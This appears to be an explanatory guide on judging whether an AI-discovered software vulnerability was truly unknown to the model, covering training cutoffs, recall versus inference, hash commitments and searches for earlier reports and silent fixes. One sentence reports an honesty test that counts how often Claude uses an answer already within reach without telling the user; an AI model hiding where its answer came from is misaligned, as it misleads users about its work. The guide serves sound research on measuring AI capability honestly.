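# How to establish that an AI-found software vulnerability was unknown to the model

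## What it means for a bug to be unknown to the model

AI language models now find security flaws in operating systems, web browsers and other widely used software, and the companies that build the models often describe these finds as discoveries. A model can produce the same correct bug report by working out the flaw from the code, by recalling it from training data, or by using a description it came across during the task.

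The question now comes up often. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026), a survey of AI vulnerability research, found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. Reports of severe bugs at least a decade old in widely used code became several times more common. Old bugs are impressive finds, but the claim that the model didn't know about them is also the most open to doubt, because people have had the longest time to write about them or about very similar bugs.

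### Terms

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to do something the software should prevent, such as reading another user's files. Once a vulnerability is public, it usually has a CVE, an entry with a unique number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the program's maintainers, the people who look after its code, do not know about. An n-day is one that someone has publicly disclosed or fixed, though many machines may still run the vulnerable version.

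Software projects and distributions reuse code from other projects. The original project is called the upstream. An upstream fix protects the projects that reuse its code only once they copy the fix, so the same bug can be an n-day in one project and a zero-day in another.

Training data, the text a model learned from, is broader than the public web. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. In the model's system card, the document describing its training and tests, Anthropic lists public internet information, public and private datasets, and synthetic text generated by other models. Anthropic's web crawler does not enter pages that require a password or sign-in. For the later Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) says in its Transparency Hub that the training data may also include user data from feedback or bug reports, and data that users have explicitly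 permitted for training.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, little or no text entered the training data. It falls some months before release. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on September 1. A bug report published in July 2026 would therefore be missing from that model's training data, but the model could still read it if it had web access.

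### Unknown to whom

"Unknown" can mean that the maintainers did not know of the bug, that no public text described it, or that the model had never been exposed to it. People who announce a discovery tend to claim all three, but any one can be true while the others are false.

Suppose a researcher describes a bug on a personal blog, the maintainers never see the post, and a crawler collects the page a year before a model's training cutoff. If the model later reports the bug, it is new to the maintainers and therefore a zero-day by the ordinary definition, even though the description was already public and in the model's training data.

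Maintainers can also know about a bug that is absent from the public record. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping the fixes. The Linux kernel has a private security list, and Tom's Hardware reports that maintainers spend their time sorting duplicates because reporters cannot see what others have already submitted. For a model to know about such a bug, the text would have to reach its training data by a private route, perhaps through a licensed dataset or a user who pasted in the report and agreed to its use. Anthropic's account of its data allows for this but gives no sign that it has happened with a security report.

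The remaining case is a bug that is publicly known but unknown to the model. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan published an account of CVE-2025-37899, a flaw in ksmbd, the Linux kernel's file-sharing server, with a link to the fix. Claude Opus 3's training data ends in August 2023, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. If Claude Opus 3 reported the flaw today without web access, the maintainers would already know about it, but the model would have found it without having seen Heelan's account.

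A bug that is missing from the public record and the maintainers' files may still be known to someone outside the project who holds it privately as a zero-day. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate, made before AI tools spread, that others rediscover only about 5.7% of such bugs each year. Willy Tarreau, a long-standing kernel maintainer whom Willison (2026) quotes, reported that the kernel security list now receives duplicates every day, in which two people have found the same bug, possibly with slightly different tools. The Linux kernel documentation says to treat any bug identified with AI assistance as public, because such bugs tend to surface among several researchers at once, often on the same day. So a claim that the maintainers did not know of a bug needs a date, possibly accurate to within hours. Duplicates are ambiguous evidence of whether a model remembered a bug, since two copies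 of one model could both find it because they remember it or because it is easy to work out from the code.

### How a model can come to know a bug

The most obvious way for a model to know about a bug is from a public report, such as a CVE entry, a mailing-list message or an article that explains how to exploit it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic asked the model to exploit a set of known Linux kernel vulnerabilities, it referred to other people's published walkthroughs in a few cases, including CVE-2024-1086.

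A silent fix, which is a code change that removes a vulnerability without any mention of it, is harder to trace. There may be no CVE and no warning to users, so a search for the bug by name finds nothing. But the change is public and shows the faulty lines beside the corrected ones, so a model trained on it has in effect been trained on the answer. The flaw may remain in an older release or in another project that copied the code before the fix.

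A bug may also resemble one in another project, either because both projects share code from one source or because they implement the same design and contain the same mistake. Text about one bug can help a model find the other, even if nobody has written about the second.

The last route is material that the model reads during the run, which does not involve training. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues gave an example in February 2026, when they set Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files. Claude first tried fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of random inputs to see what crashes it, and then tried analysing the code directly. When neither worked, it read the project's recorded history of changes, found a security fix, and looked for other places that called the same function without the protection. It found one and built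 a file that crashed the program. A training cutoff does not prevent this, because the useful text was on the machine. Anthropic measures the problem in one of its honesty tests, where the answer to a programming task is already within the model's reach, for instance in a newer version of the software that contains the fix. The company counts how often Claude uses the answer without telling the user.

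### Recall, transfer and inference

These routes all concern what text was available, which is separate from how the model arrived at its finding. Prior exposure means that the training data contained text that describes, fixes or closely resembles the bug. Recall means producing the finding from stored knowledge of that same bug. Transfer means recognising a flaw in new code from knowledge of a similar public bug. Inference from the code means working out the flaw from the code itself, with only general programming and security knowledge.

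The Ghostscript finding was transfer, in which Claude took the similar bug from the project's history rather than from memory. Another of the February findings looks like inference. CGIF, a library for writing GIF images, assumed that compressed data would always be smaller than the original. GIF uses LZW compression, which builds a table of repeated patterns and inserts a "clear" token into the output when the table is full. Claude worked out that an input that kept filling the table would make the compressed output larger than the original and overrun the memory set aside for it.

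A third case, in the smart-card program OpenSC, is harder to classify. Claude searched for calls to functions that are often misused and found several uses of `strcat`, which joins pieces of text without checking that the result fits. C programmers are taught that `strcat` is dangerous, so this counts as inference from general knowledge, but the difference between a general lesson and a remembered family of bugs is a matter of degree. In all of these cases, a convincing explanation is weak evidence against recall, since a model that remembered a bug could explain it just as well.

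*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) describes a run that rules out one of the routes. Heelan was testing OpenAI's o3 model on a ksmbd bug that he had found by hand. It was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. o3 found the bug in 8 of 100 runs when given the code for the relevant command, and in 1 of 100 when given the code for all the commands, about 12,000 lines. In the other outputs of the larger experiment, Heelan noticed a report of a similar bug that he had not known about, in which the logoff command released a user record while another connection could still be using it.

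The model, o3, had no tools and could not look anything up. It had only the code, a short description of ksmbd, and the instruction to search for use-after-free bugs. A reader of the post objected that the new bug was closely related to the one under test. It is, because both bugs involve releasing the same record too early. But this similarity is more relevant to how hard the bug was to find than to whether o3 had seen it before. The set-up cannot rule out that o3 applied what it had learned from older ksmbd bugs in its training data.

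Exposure does not guarantee recall, either. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) tested models on 834 Linux kernel samples, some of which were nominally contaminated, meaning they appeared to overlap with training data. Of the contaminated samples, 84% carried no usable memory signal, because the vulnerable function was missing from the data or matched to the wrong entry. A name match between a bug and a dataset is therefore weak evidence that the model saw the bug. Contamination also gave no measurable advantage in these tests, but that result deserves less weight because the best detection score was 52.1%, about two points above chance. Models that can barely do the task are a poor guide to how a much stronger model would use what it has read.

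### The argument that a zero-day must be genuine

Anthropic has offered a short way past all of this. In their April 2026 post, Carlini and colleagues explain that tests on known vulnerabilities make it hard to tell a new ability from a remembered solution. They therefore turned to zero-days, which they define as bugs "not previously known to exist", and concluded that "a model's discovery of a zero-day must be genuine". Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

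1. The bug that the model reported is a zero-day.
2. A zero-day is a bug that nobody previously knew to exist.
3. Nobody can have written about a bug that nobody knew to exist, so the training data contained no text about it.
4. A model cannot recall what its training data did not contain.
5. The model therefore found the bug by some means other than recall.

If literally nobody knew about a bug, the model cannot have learned of it from public text. Training data also includes private datasets, so the bug must be absent from every text that could have reached the model's developer. The discovery is then genuine in the sense that the model did not recall that bug. However, the model may still have applied what it learned from a similar, well-documented bug in another project.

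It is hard to show that a reported bug is a zero-day in this strong sense. A finder can usually show that the latest version still contains the flaw and that the maintainers accepted the report and fixed it, which is evidence about what the maintainers knew. This fits the definition that Anthropic researchers had used a month earlier in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which described zero-days as flaws "unknown to the software's maintainers". Someone may still have written about a bug that meets this definition, because the maintainers of one project may be unaware of a blog post, or of a fix in code that shares an ancestor with theirs. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* makes this objection to Anthropic's best-known example, arguing that MIT had patched a related branch of the code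 in 2007.

So the argument holds for one meaning of "zero-day", but the evidence usually offered supports only the other. To show that the argument applies to a particular bug, someone has to establish, by searching, that no earlier text described or fixed it. Running the model offline, as Carlini and colleagues did by isolating the test container from the internet, stops the model from looking things up on the web but doesn't affect what it learned in training.

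### From old Firefox bugs to current code

Concern that models might remember known bugs had already changed how Anthropic tested them. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities. Ben Asher and colleagues wanted a harder test, so they collected past Firefox CVEs and asked Claude to find them in old versions of the browser. Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of them. The result surprised the team, but they were unsure how far to trust it because some of the CVEs might have been in the training data.

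They then had Claude search the current version of Firefox. After twenty minutes it reported a use-after-free in the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. By the time the researchers had checked and submitted that bug, Claude had produced fifty more inputs that caused crashes. The researchers went on to scan nearly 6,000 source files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla issued 22 CVEs, 14 of them for high-severity bugs. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* classes the other 90 bugs as not security-sensitive. Some of the minor ones were the kind that fuzzing usually finds.

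Looking for bugs in the current version instead of historical CVEs was an improvement. A historical CVE comes with a public entry, a fix and often a discussion, any of which a model might have memorized. A bug still present in the current version usually has no published fix in that project. Ben Asher and colleagues say that novel bugs in the current version "by definition, can't have been reported before". That is true of novel bugs, but a bug in the current version is not necessarily novel. Its presence shows only that a fix has not shipped, and it may have been reported in the bug tracker months earlier.

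Mozilla is best able to check for that, because it can see its private reports. Its engineers described many of the bugs as previously unknown. The system they later built for their own searches, which used Mythos Preview to identify 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150, includes a step that compares new findings with known issues. Together these are good evidence that the maintainers did not know of the bugs. Mozilla's tracker cannot show whether the same mistakes had appeared in another browser and been written up publicly. The crash that a test case produces shows that the bug is real, but not who knew of it.

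### Why the difference matters for measuring ability

A maintainer has to fix a real bug regardless of how the model found it, but the method matters for predicting what the model will do next. Through recall, a model can find only bugs that somebody has already written about and that remain unfixed somewhere. Through inference, it can also find bugs in code written last week or in a company's private code that no crawler has collected. Transfer also works on new code, but only to the extent that the code resembles something with a known flaw.

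A benchmark score can count bugs the model remembers along with bugs it discovers. *OpenAnt* (2026) notes that Juliet, the OWASP Benchmark and collections of reproduced CVEs are openly available and so likely to be in the training data of models that work with code, which means high accuracy on them may reflect memorisation. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark built from 26 public Python projects, acknowledges the same weakness and tries to limit it with 120 traps, which are pieces of safe code that a scanner should not flag. The traps can catch a model that remembers only that a certain file was vulnerable, but a model that remembers the exact faulty function would find the bug and avoid the trap.

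Two models could each report fifty real bugs in well-known open-source projects, one by recalling them all and the other by inferring them all. Only the second would be useful for examining a company's own unpublished software, but the company could not tell from the fifty reports alone which model that was. Researchers can look for evidence of recall by comparing a model's results on bugs published before and after its training cutoff.

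## Recording the bug, the model and the run before checking

Checking a discovery claim involves comparing the bug with older reports, the dates of those reports with the model's training data, and the model's finding with what it could read during the run. The finder should record the details of the bug, the model and the run before searching for earlier reports. Someone who describes a bug only after seeing a similar old one may unintentionally word it so that the two look different.

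The record of the bug should include its root cause, the affected function and versions, the commit that introduced it and a proof of concept. The record of the model should include its exact version and what the developer has published about its training dates. The record of the run should include the dates, the prompt, the tools, the full transcript and the choices people made, such as which project to search and which of the model's reports to keep.

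The record should also state what the model is claimed to have done. Calif's *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell* (2026) gives start and finish times for a run on March 29, 2026, in which Claude wrote a working attack on CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. FreeBSD had published the flaw three days earlier, so the log is evidence that Claude could exploit a known bug, but not that it found one.

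### Stating the root cause

CVE-2026-4747 is in the code that checks who is sending a request to FreeBSD's file server. According to *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, Anthropic's public entry for the bug, the function `svc_rpc_gss_validate()` sets aside 128 bytes of memory, writes a 32-byte header there, and then copies in the sender's credentials without checking that they fit. The credentials can be up to 400 bytes long, but only 96 bytes are left, so an attacker can overwrite up to 304 bytes of neighbouring memory.

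A useful description names the faulty operation, the missing check and the input that an attacker controls. One version should use the names in the code, for searching the project's own history. A second should leave them out, because programmers rename functions and other projects may contain the same mistake under different names. For this bug, the second version could read: "A server that uses RPCSEC_GSS authentication copies the caller's credentials into a fixed-size buffer without checking their length." It keeps the name RPCSEC_GSS because other projects implement this published protocol under the same name.

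The commit that introduced a bug gives the earliest date at which anyone could have described it in that project. In the report to FreeBSD, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic traced this one to commit a9148abd9da5, from November 3, 2008. Sometimes two commits matter. Carlini and colleagues describe a bug in the video library FFmpeg that began with a mistake in 2003 but became a vulnerability only when a programmer reorganised the code in 2010. A record should give both dates, since someone could have pointed out the mistake between 2003 and 2010 without calling it a security flaw.

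### Deciding whether two reports describe one bug

Two reports describe the same bug if one minimal fix resolves both. To test this, the finder makes the smallest change that stops one proof of concept, then runs the other against the changed program. If an old report has no proof of concept, the finder can apply the old fix to the vulnerable code and see whether the new proof of concept still works. The fix has to be minimal because a broad change, such as switching off a whole feature, would also stop unrelated bugs.

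The choice of proof of concept also affects how many bugs a test counts. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-5DFBSQR9 · freebsd/freebsd-src* covers a single report of two FreeBSD bugs. The terminal code kept using a session record after the system had released it, and the memory-management code treated a large block of a user's data as its own tables. Each bug had its own introducing commit, fix and CVE. Carlini attached an attack that relied on both bugs. Fixing either one would have stopped it, so a test using only that attack would have counted them as one bug. Carlini also attached a separate crashing program for each bug. The program for the memory-management bug would still cause a crash after the terminal code was fixed, which shows that there are two bugs.

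The one-fix test can count two bugs as separate even when a model had already seen one and the other is similar. Carlini told FreeBSD that a second copy of the code behind CVE-2026-4747, in a library outside the kernel, had the same undersized buffer. The test counts two bugs because enlarging the kernel's buffer would not repair the library. But a model that had read about either bug would find the other much more easily.

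Comparing crash traces, the records of what the program was doing when it failed, is not a reliable substitute for the test, because a trace shows where the damage surfaced, which may be far from the root cause. With CVE-2026-4747, the crash happens when the function returns, after the faulty copy has overwritten the return address. On the dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its findings, one bug in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP is titled "Heap-buffer-overflow in sanitizer_common_interceptors.inc:827". That line is in the error-detection tool, not in FreeRDP, and unrelated bugs can produce the same label. The finding also has two CVE numbers, so counting CVEs would not have helped either.

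Traces can even get the type of bug wrong. Carlini and colleagues mention a Linux flaw that an automated tool classed as an out-of-bounds read because the tool reports only the first bad access. The kernel then wrote using the same faulty position, so someone searching old reports for a write bug could have missed the flaw.

Duplicates are common enough to distort large counts. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) records that three of the company's totals fell in November, mainly because many findings it had reported turned out to be duplicates of its other findings.

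### Dating what the model could know

The published training cutoff is the usual starting point, but developers do not always define it the same way. For some models, Anthropic's documentation has listed both the date when the training data ends and an earlier date up to which the model's knowledge is most reliable. The later date matters for a discovery claim, because a single text about the bug in the training data could be enough for the model to have learned of it. The record should include the developer's definition as well as the date.

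A cutoff may also cover only pretraining, when a model learns from a very large body of text. Later post-training, which uses example answers, practice tasks and feedback, may draw on newer material. For example, if a developer built practice tasks from recent code changes, a model could learn about a fix published after its stated cutoff.

When the developer does not date its post-training data, the release date of the weights gives the latest date that data could have. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and they cannot reflect text written after the developer fixed them. The release date is often months later than the cutoff, but it does not depend on the developer's account of its data. It applies only to those exact weights, and a developer can put an updated model behind the same product name, so the record needs the full version identifier.

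For an unreleased model, the date of the run sets the latest possible date for its training data. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but flyingpenguin, citing the system card, dates its internal use from February 24. Carlini reported CVE-2026-4747 to FreeBSD on March 19. Whichever version of the model Carlini used, it cannot have learned from FreeBSD's fix, which came out about a week later. It could still have learned from older material, including the 2007 MIT patch that flyingpenguin considers the source of the finding.

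### Which Claude model found CVE-2026-4747

FreeBSD's advisory of March 26 credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". Twelve days later, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found the bug. flyingpenguin suspected that the credit belonged to Claude Opus 4.6, which Carlini and colleagues had used for the bug-finding work they published in February. The evidence was circumstantial. The researcher, company and reporting process were the same, and the advisory did not name a model.

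On April 21, flyingpenguin added an update reporting that Carlini had written to confirm the model was Mythos Preview. The critic accepted this and said the credit had been vague to keep an unannounced product name out of the advisory.

A second email described the workflow. Carlini had written a scaffold, a program that gives the model its instructions and tools and collects the results. Carlini then set up a FreeBSD environment, changed "Linux" to "FreeBSD" in the scaffold and started the run. Mythos Preview found the bug and ranked it as the most severe. Carlini then gave the model a separate scaffold for writing exploits, which it used to build the attack.

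Carlini ran the experiment and is the best available source, so the model was very probably Mythos Preview. But the only evidence is his word, and the workflow is public only through a critic's summary of an email. The workflow in that summary differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's post, where Carlini and colleagues say they used the scaffold from their OpenBSD search and added a request to write exploits. The difference casts little doubt on which model it was, but a published prompt and transcript would have explained it.

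How much people guided the model is also disputed. Carlini and colleagues write that no human was involved after the initial request. flyingpenguin objects that a person had pointed the scaffold at FreeBSD's RPCSEC_GSS code. Anthropic says a person chose FreeBSD, but the model ranked the files by how likely they were to contain bugs and then searched hundreds of them. This matters because a person who knew about an old RPCSEC_GSS bug and sent the model straight to that code would have supplied part of the answer. The transcript would show whether a person or the model chose that code.

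Other credit lines are just as vague. AWS thanked only "Anthropic" for reporting CVE-2026-5747, a flaw in its Firecracker software. In April 2026, FreeBSD released two more fixes with the same credit to "Claude". In *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude*, a FreeBSD developer posting as cracauer@ could not tell whether the public Claude or Mythos had found the bugs.

A reply in that thread quotes Colin Percival, who leads FreeBSD's release engineering, asking people who report security bugs to say whether they used AI and, preferably, to name the specific model. Percival wanted maintainers to know what current AI can do, and to consider using a model themselves if it was producing many good reports. The same information would help anyone checking a discovery claim, because a test for recall is of little use if run on the wrong model.

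### What a hash commitment proves

Finders often cannot publish a bug, or the name of an unreleased model, straight away. They can still prove later that they had a particular document by publishing its hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from the file. Even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same one. Anthropic uses a family of formulas called SHA-3. The procedure is:

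1. The finder writes the report and saves it as a file.
2. The finder computes the file's hash.
3. The finder publishes the hash in a place where others can confirm the date.
4. Once it is safe to do so, the finder publishes the file.
5. Anyone can compute the hash of the published file and compare it with the earlier one.

If the hashes match, the file existed by the date in step 3. In their April post, Carlini and colleagues published fifteen such hashes for bugs and exploits in browsers, operating systems, cryptography libraries and other software. They note that a hash does not prove what is in a file, which "could be empty". They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the bug. For any bug reported by the day of the post, that period ended by August 20.

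The post still lists all fifteen hashes, and it is unclear whether Anthropic has released the document behind any of them. Two of the hashes are for a FreeBSD report and its proof of concept. These may concern the pair of FreeBSD bugs described above, which Anthropic has since published, but the entry for that pair gives a different hash and does not mention the April hashes.

In May Anthropic started a separate public ledger with one hash for each finding. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the site in a May 23 mailing-list message, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, which is independent evidence that it was public by then. On June 9 VulnCheck, a security company, noted that Anthropic still hadn't revealed ten findings that were past its 90-day deadline. By November the ledger had 7,349 entries, and Anthropic had revealed dozens of them, including the one for CVE-2026-4747.

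That entry shows why the date needs checking. Anthropic marks it as committed on March 20, 2026, but the hashed document contains a creation time of May 14. Unless someone entered a future date, nobody could have computed this hash in March. Anthropic acknowledges on the dashboard that the commitment date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the hash. The document also dates the discovery to a day after Carlini sent the report. By May 14 the bug had been public for seven weeks, so FreeBSD's advisory is much better evidence of when Anthropic had it.

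Even a well-dated hash does not show that the contents were new. Someone could copy a bug description from an old blog post, publish its hash and reveal the description a year later, and the hashes would match. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 18 revealed findings in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Some of these bugs may have been unknown when Claude found them and fixed while the reports were waiting for review, but the hashes cannot distinguish those from bugs that were already public.

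The document that Anthropic hashes covers the bug's location, description and reproduction steps, among other things, but has no field for the model version, prompt or transcript. A finder could add all three to the document and send its hash to a public mailing list, which would give it an independent date. Hashing the whole record is better than hashing only the model's name, because anyone could work out the name by hashing a list of likely ones and looking for a match.

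### A sample record

Fernleaf, an image library, and Example-4, an AI model, are both invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Example-4 found a bug in Fernleaf that the finder believes to be new. It did not write an exploit. |
| Root cause, with names | `load_tiles()` multiplies `tile_count` by `tile_size` as 32-bit numbers. A large result wraps around to a small one, so the function reserves too little memory and then writes past the end. |
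| Root cause, without names | An image reader multiplies two numbers from the file without checking for overflow, and uses the result as the size of the memory it fills. |
| Affected versions | 2.1 to 4.3. The finder ran the proof of concept on 2.1, 3.0 and 4.3. |
| Code searched | Version 4.3, commit 91be04d |
| Introducing commit | 3f9a2c1, May 14, 2016 |
| Minimal fix | Reject the file if the multiplication would overflow. This stops the proof of concept. |
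| Proof of concept | `tiles-min.fln`, 212 bytes. The crash appears in `write_row()`, which is not the faulty function. |
| Model | Example-4, version `example-4-2026-08-11`, through the developer's API |
| Training dates | Published cutoff: March 2026, defined as the end of the pretraining data. Post-training data: no date published. Release of weights: August 11, 2026. |
| Run | September 3, 2026, 14:05 to 16:40 UTC |
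| Prompt | "Find a memory-safety bug in this program. Start with the file named below." The full text, including the system prompt, is in `prompt.txt`. |
| Tools and access | Command line, compiler and debugger. No internet. The finder deleted the project's commit history but left its changelog in place. |
| Transcript | `run-17.jsonl`, complete, with all tool output |
| Other runs | 40 runs on 40 files. Run 17 alone reported this bug. Six other reports were false. |
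| Human choices | The finder chose Fernleaf because it is widely used. The model ranked the files. After the run, the finder shortened the proof of concept. |
| Disclosure | The finder told the maintainers on September 5. They confirmed the bug on September 6. |
| Hash | SHA-3-512 of the rest of this record and its files, posted to a public mailing list on September 7 |
| Still to check | Earlier reports, silent fixes, related code, the changelog and the model's recall |

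## Searching for earlier reports and unannounced fixes

The first open item in the sample record is whether anyone had already reported or fixed the bug in the same code. Any report or fix that predates the model's run shows the bug was not new. Only text that predates the release of the model's weights could be in its training data, so the finder needs the date of each report or fix.

### Where to search

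The steps below are ordered roughly from quickest to slowest. Each source misses different bugs, so finding nothing at one step is not a reason to skip the next.

| Step | Source | What to look for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CVE and advisory databases | Entries for the program that concern the same file, function or feature | Bugs without a CVE, and recent bugs whose entries are not out yet |
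| 2 | The project's issue tracker | Open and closed issues, and proposed changes that nobody merged | Private reports, and old issues lost when the project changed trackers |
| 3 | Mailing lists, blogs and audit reports | Descriptions of the same mistake, under any name | Closed lists, deleted pages and redacted findings |
| 4 | Fuzzing dashboards | Crashes in the faulty function, or in code that uses the damaged memory | Bugs that the fuzzer's inputs never reach |
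| 5 | Distribution trackers | Patches that Debian, Red Hat and others apply to their own copies | Programs that the distribution does not ship |
| 6 | Commits on every branch | Changes to the faulty lines or the function around them | Private branches, and fixes made elsewhere in the code |
| 7 | The maintainers | An earlier report or fix, and its date | Anything they have forgotten or may not disclose |

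The finder should search with two descriptions of the root cause, one that uses names from the code and one that doesn't. Milder words such as "crash" or "hang" are also worth trying, because the first person to encounter a bug often underestimates its severity. Logging the search terms, dates and near misses, with the reason for rejecting each one, lets someone else check the search without repeating it.

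The CVE catalogue is easy to search, but an entry can appear well after the flaw is public. MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), the entry for a flaw in the database library SQLite, gives June 27, 2025 as the date the flaw became public. The entry appeared on July 15, so a search of the catalogue would have missed the flaw for 18 days. Delays may have grown since then. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, writes that GitHub now takes weeks to review some advisories, which delays CVE numbers for projects that get them from GitHub.

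Fuzzing dashboards deserve more attention than they usually get. Syzbot, for example, automatically fuzzes the Linux kernel and publishes the crashes it finds. According to Lbath and colleagues, developers fixed only 26% of syzbot's 8,387 reports from 2019 to 2023 within 90 days. A kernel bug and its crash trace can therefore be public for months while the latest kernel still contains the bug. A model that reported the same bug would seem to have discovered it, because its proof of concept would work and no fix would exist.

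### Silent fixes

Many silent fixes come from developers who do not realise that a bug is a vulnerability. They repair a crash or replace an old function while tidying up, and that removes the flaw. Others know that the bug is a vulnerability but leave this out of the commit message so that attackers reading the project's history won't learn of the flaw before users have updated.

A project's procedures can have the same effect. Daubois explains that the team behind PHP, the programming language used by much of the web, treats a report as "hardening work" if the problem falls short of a vulnerability but fixing it would still make PHP sturdier. If the team misjudges such a report, the public history will contain the fix for a real vulnerability under a harmless label.

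Silent fixes are hard to count because a researcher first has to find changes that nobody labelled, so any rate depends partly on how good the detection method is. *ARVO* (2026), a collection of reproducible bugs from open-source projects, gives some sense of the scale by noting that most bugs have no CVE, though many of them will not be security flaws. *On the Informativeness of Security Commit Messages* (2026) found that how much these messages reveal differs significantly between software ecosystems. If a project's developers usually write "fix bug", a search of its commit messages for "overflow" that finds nothing is only weak evidence that no overflow was fixed.

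Researchers have trained machine-learning tools to pick out likely security patches from a project's commits. *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Localization* (2025) notes that these tools flag patches without linking them to particular vulnerabilities. That is enough for distribution maintainers who want warning of unannounced fixes, but someone who has already found a bug must still work out whether one of the flagged commits fixed it.

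Unannounced fixes are hard to find because there are so many commits to search. *Favia* (2026), which presents a tool for finding fixes, puts the Linux kernel's history at over 1.4 million commits, any of which could be the fix. It also describes two similar commits to the database software POMM, which had a flaw (CVE-2014-100019) that let attackers run their own database commands. Both commits changed how the program handled slashes, but only one fixed the flaw.

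*ARVO* describes automatically finding a vulnerability's fix as an unsolved problem, even with a proof of concept, largely because old versions of programs are hard to rebuild and test. Most tools match keywords instead, and they are less accurate for bugs without a CVE. A link to a fix in a CVE entry also needs checking, because the catalogue records reported patches without verifying them.

### Searching the code's history

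The finder has an advantage over a general-purpose detector, which is knowing the faulty line. Most open-source projects keep their history in Git, a program that records every change. With Git, the search goes as follows:

1. Fetch every branch, including old release branches and proposed changes that the project never merged.
2. Run `git log --all -S"text"` with a distinctive part of the faulty line. This lists the commits that added or removed that text.
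3. Run `git log -L` on the faulty function, one branch at a time. This lists the changes to the function, including a length check that someone added above the faulty line, which step 2 would miss.
4. Run the proof of concept on the newest development code.
5. If it no longer works there, use `git bisect` to find the change that stopped it.
6. Copy that change to the vulnerable version and check that the proof of concept stops working there too. Then undo the change in the newest version and check that the proof of concept works again.

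`git bisect` runs a binary search between a version that is vulnerable and one that is not. It picks a commit halfway between them for the finder to test, and each test rules out half of the remaining commits. A thousand commits take about 10 tests, and 1.4 million would take about 21. A release usually has its own branch, so the finder should check that the proof of concept works at the commit where that branch split from the development branch, then start the search there.

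If the proof of concept still works on the newest code in a branch, nobody has completely fixed the bug there, though another branch may have a fix.

A proof of concept can also stop working while the root cause remains. The newer version may reject the file earlier, arrange memory differently or switch the feature off by default. Some fixes are also incomplete. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. The finder should read the change, look for the faulty operation in the new code and try variations of the input. Building the program with AddressSanitizer also helps, because it reports bad memory accesses even when the program would otherwise keep running.

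An incomplete fix still counts as an earlier public trace of a vulnerability, because a model trained on it might have learned where the problem was.

The date on a commit is weak evidence of when the fix became public. Git takes it from the developer's computer, and a developer can write a fix in private and publish it weeks later. The merge record on the code-hosting site, a mailing-list message or the first release with the fix gives a better date. Closed-source software has no public commit history, so the finder has to compare the compiled programs from before and after an update.

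### A worked example

Tarnbox, an archive program, and Example-5, an AI model, are both invented.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12, 2010 | A Tarnbox commit adds code that copies a file name into 256 bytes of memory without checking its length. |
| November 4, 2025 | The project releases version 6.2, which still has the flaw. |
| January 20, 2026 | The development branch stops accepting archives in an outdated format. |
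| March 9, 2026 | A commit titled "Tidy up name handling" on the development branch sets aside as much memory as the name needs. |
| May 31, 2026 | Example-5's published training cutoff |
| July 14, 2026 | The developer releases Example-5's weights. |
| August 18, 2026 | Example-5, running offline, reports the flaw in version 6.2, which is still the latest release. |

The finder searches the CVE catalogue, issue tracker, mailing lists, dashboards and distribution trackers, and finds no earlier report of the bug. The proof of concept crashes version 6.2. So far, the bug looks like a sixteen-year-old zero-day.

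The finder then tries the newest development code, which does not crash. `git bisect` takes 11 tests to search about 1,300 commits and trace the change to the commit from January 20. The proof of concept happened to be in the outdated format, so the program now rejects it before reaching the faulty code. The commit did not change anything related to file names.

The finder rewrites the proof of concept in the current format. It now crashes version 6.2 and the January development code, but not the August code. A second bisection leads to the March 9 commit. When the finder applies that change to version 6.2, the crash stops, so the commit fixed the same bug.

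The bug was therefore an n-day when Example-5 reported it. The fix had been public for more than five months, including 83 days before the training cutoff, so it may have been in the training data. The report is still useful, because everyone who runs version 6.2 is vulnerable and the developers may not have known they had fixed a security flaw. But the finder can't say the bug was new, and needs other evidence before saying the model had not seen the fix.

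The conclusion about the model depends on when the developers published the fix. If they had published it in June, after the cutoff but before the release of the weights, it could have reached the model only through post-training data. If they had published it on August 1, it could not have been in the training data, and the model could have seen it only if a copy was on the machine during the run.

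### AI reports of bugs that were already known

This situation is common in the Linux kernel. In a May 2026 message that GamingOnLinux (2026) reproduces, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, writes that maintainers keep having to reply "that was already fixed a week/month ago" and point to the public discussion. A fix that recent is probably too new to be in the training data of the model that found the bug. The reporters more likely searched a release or an older copy of the code without checking the development branch.

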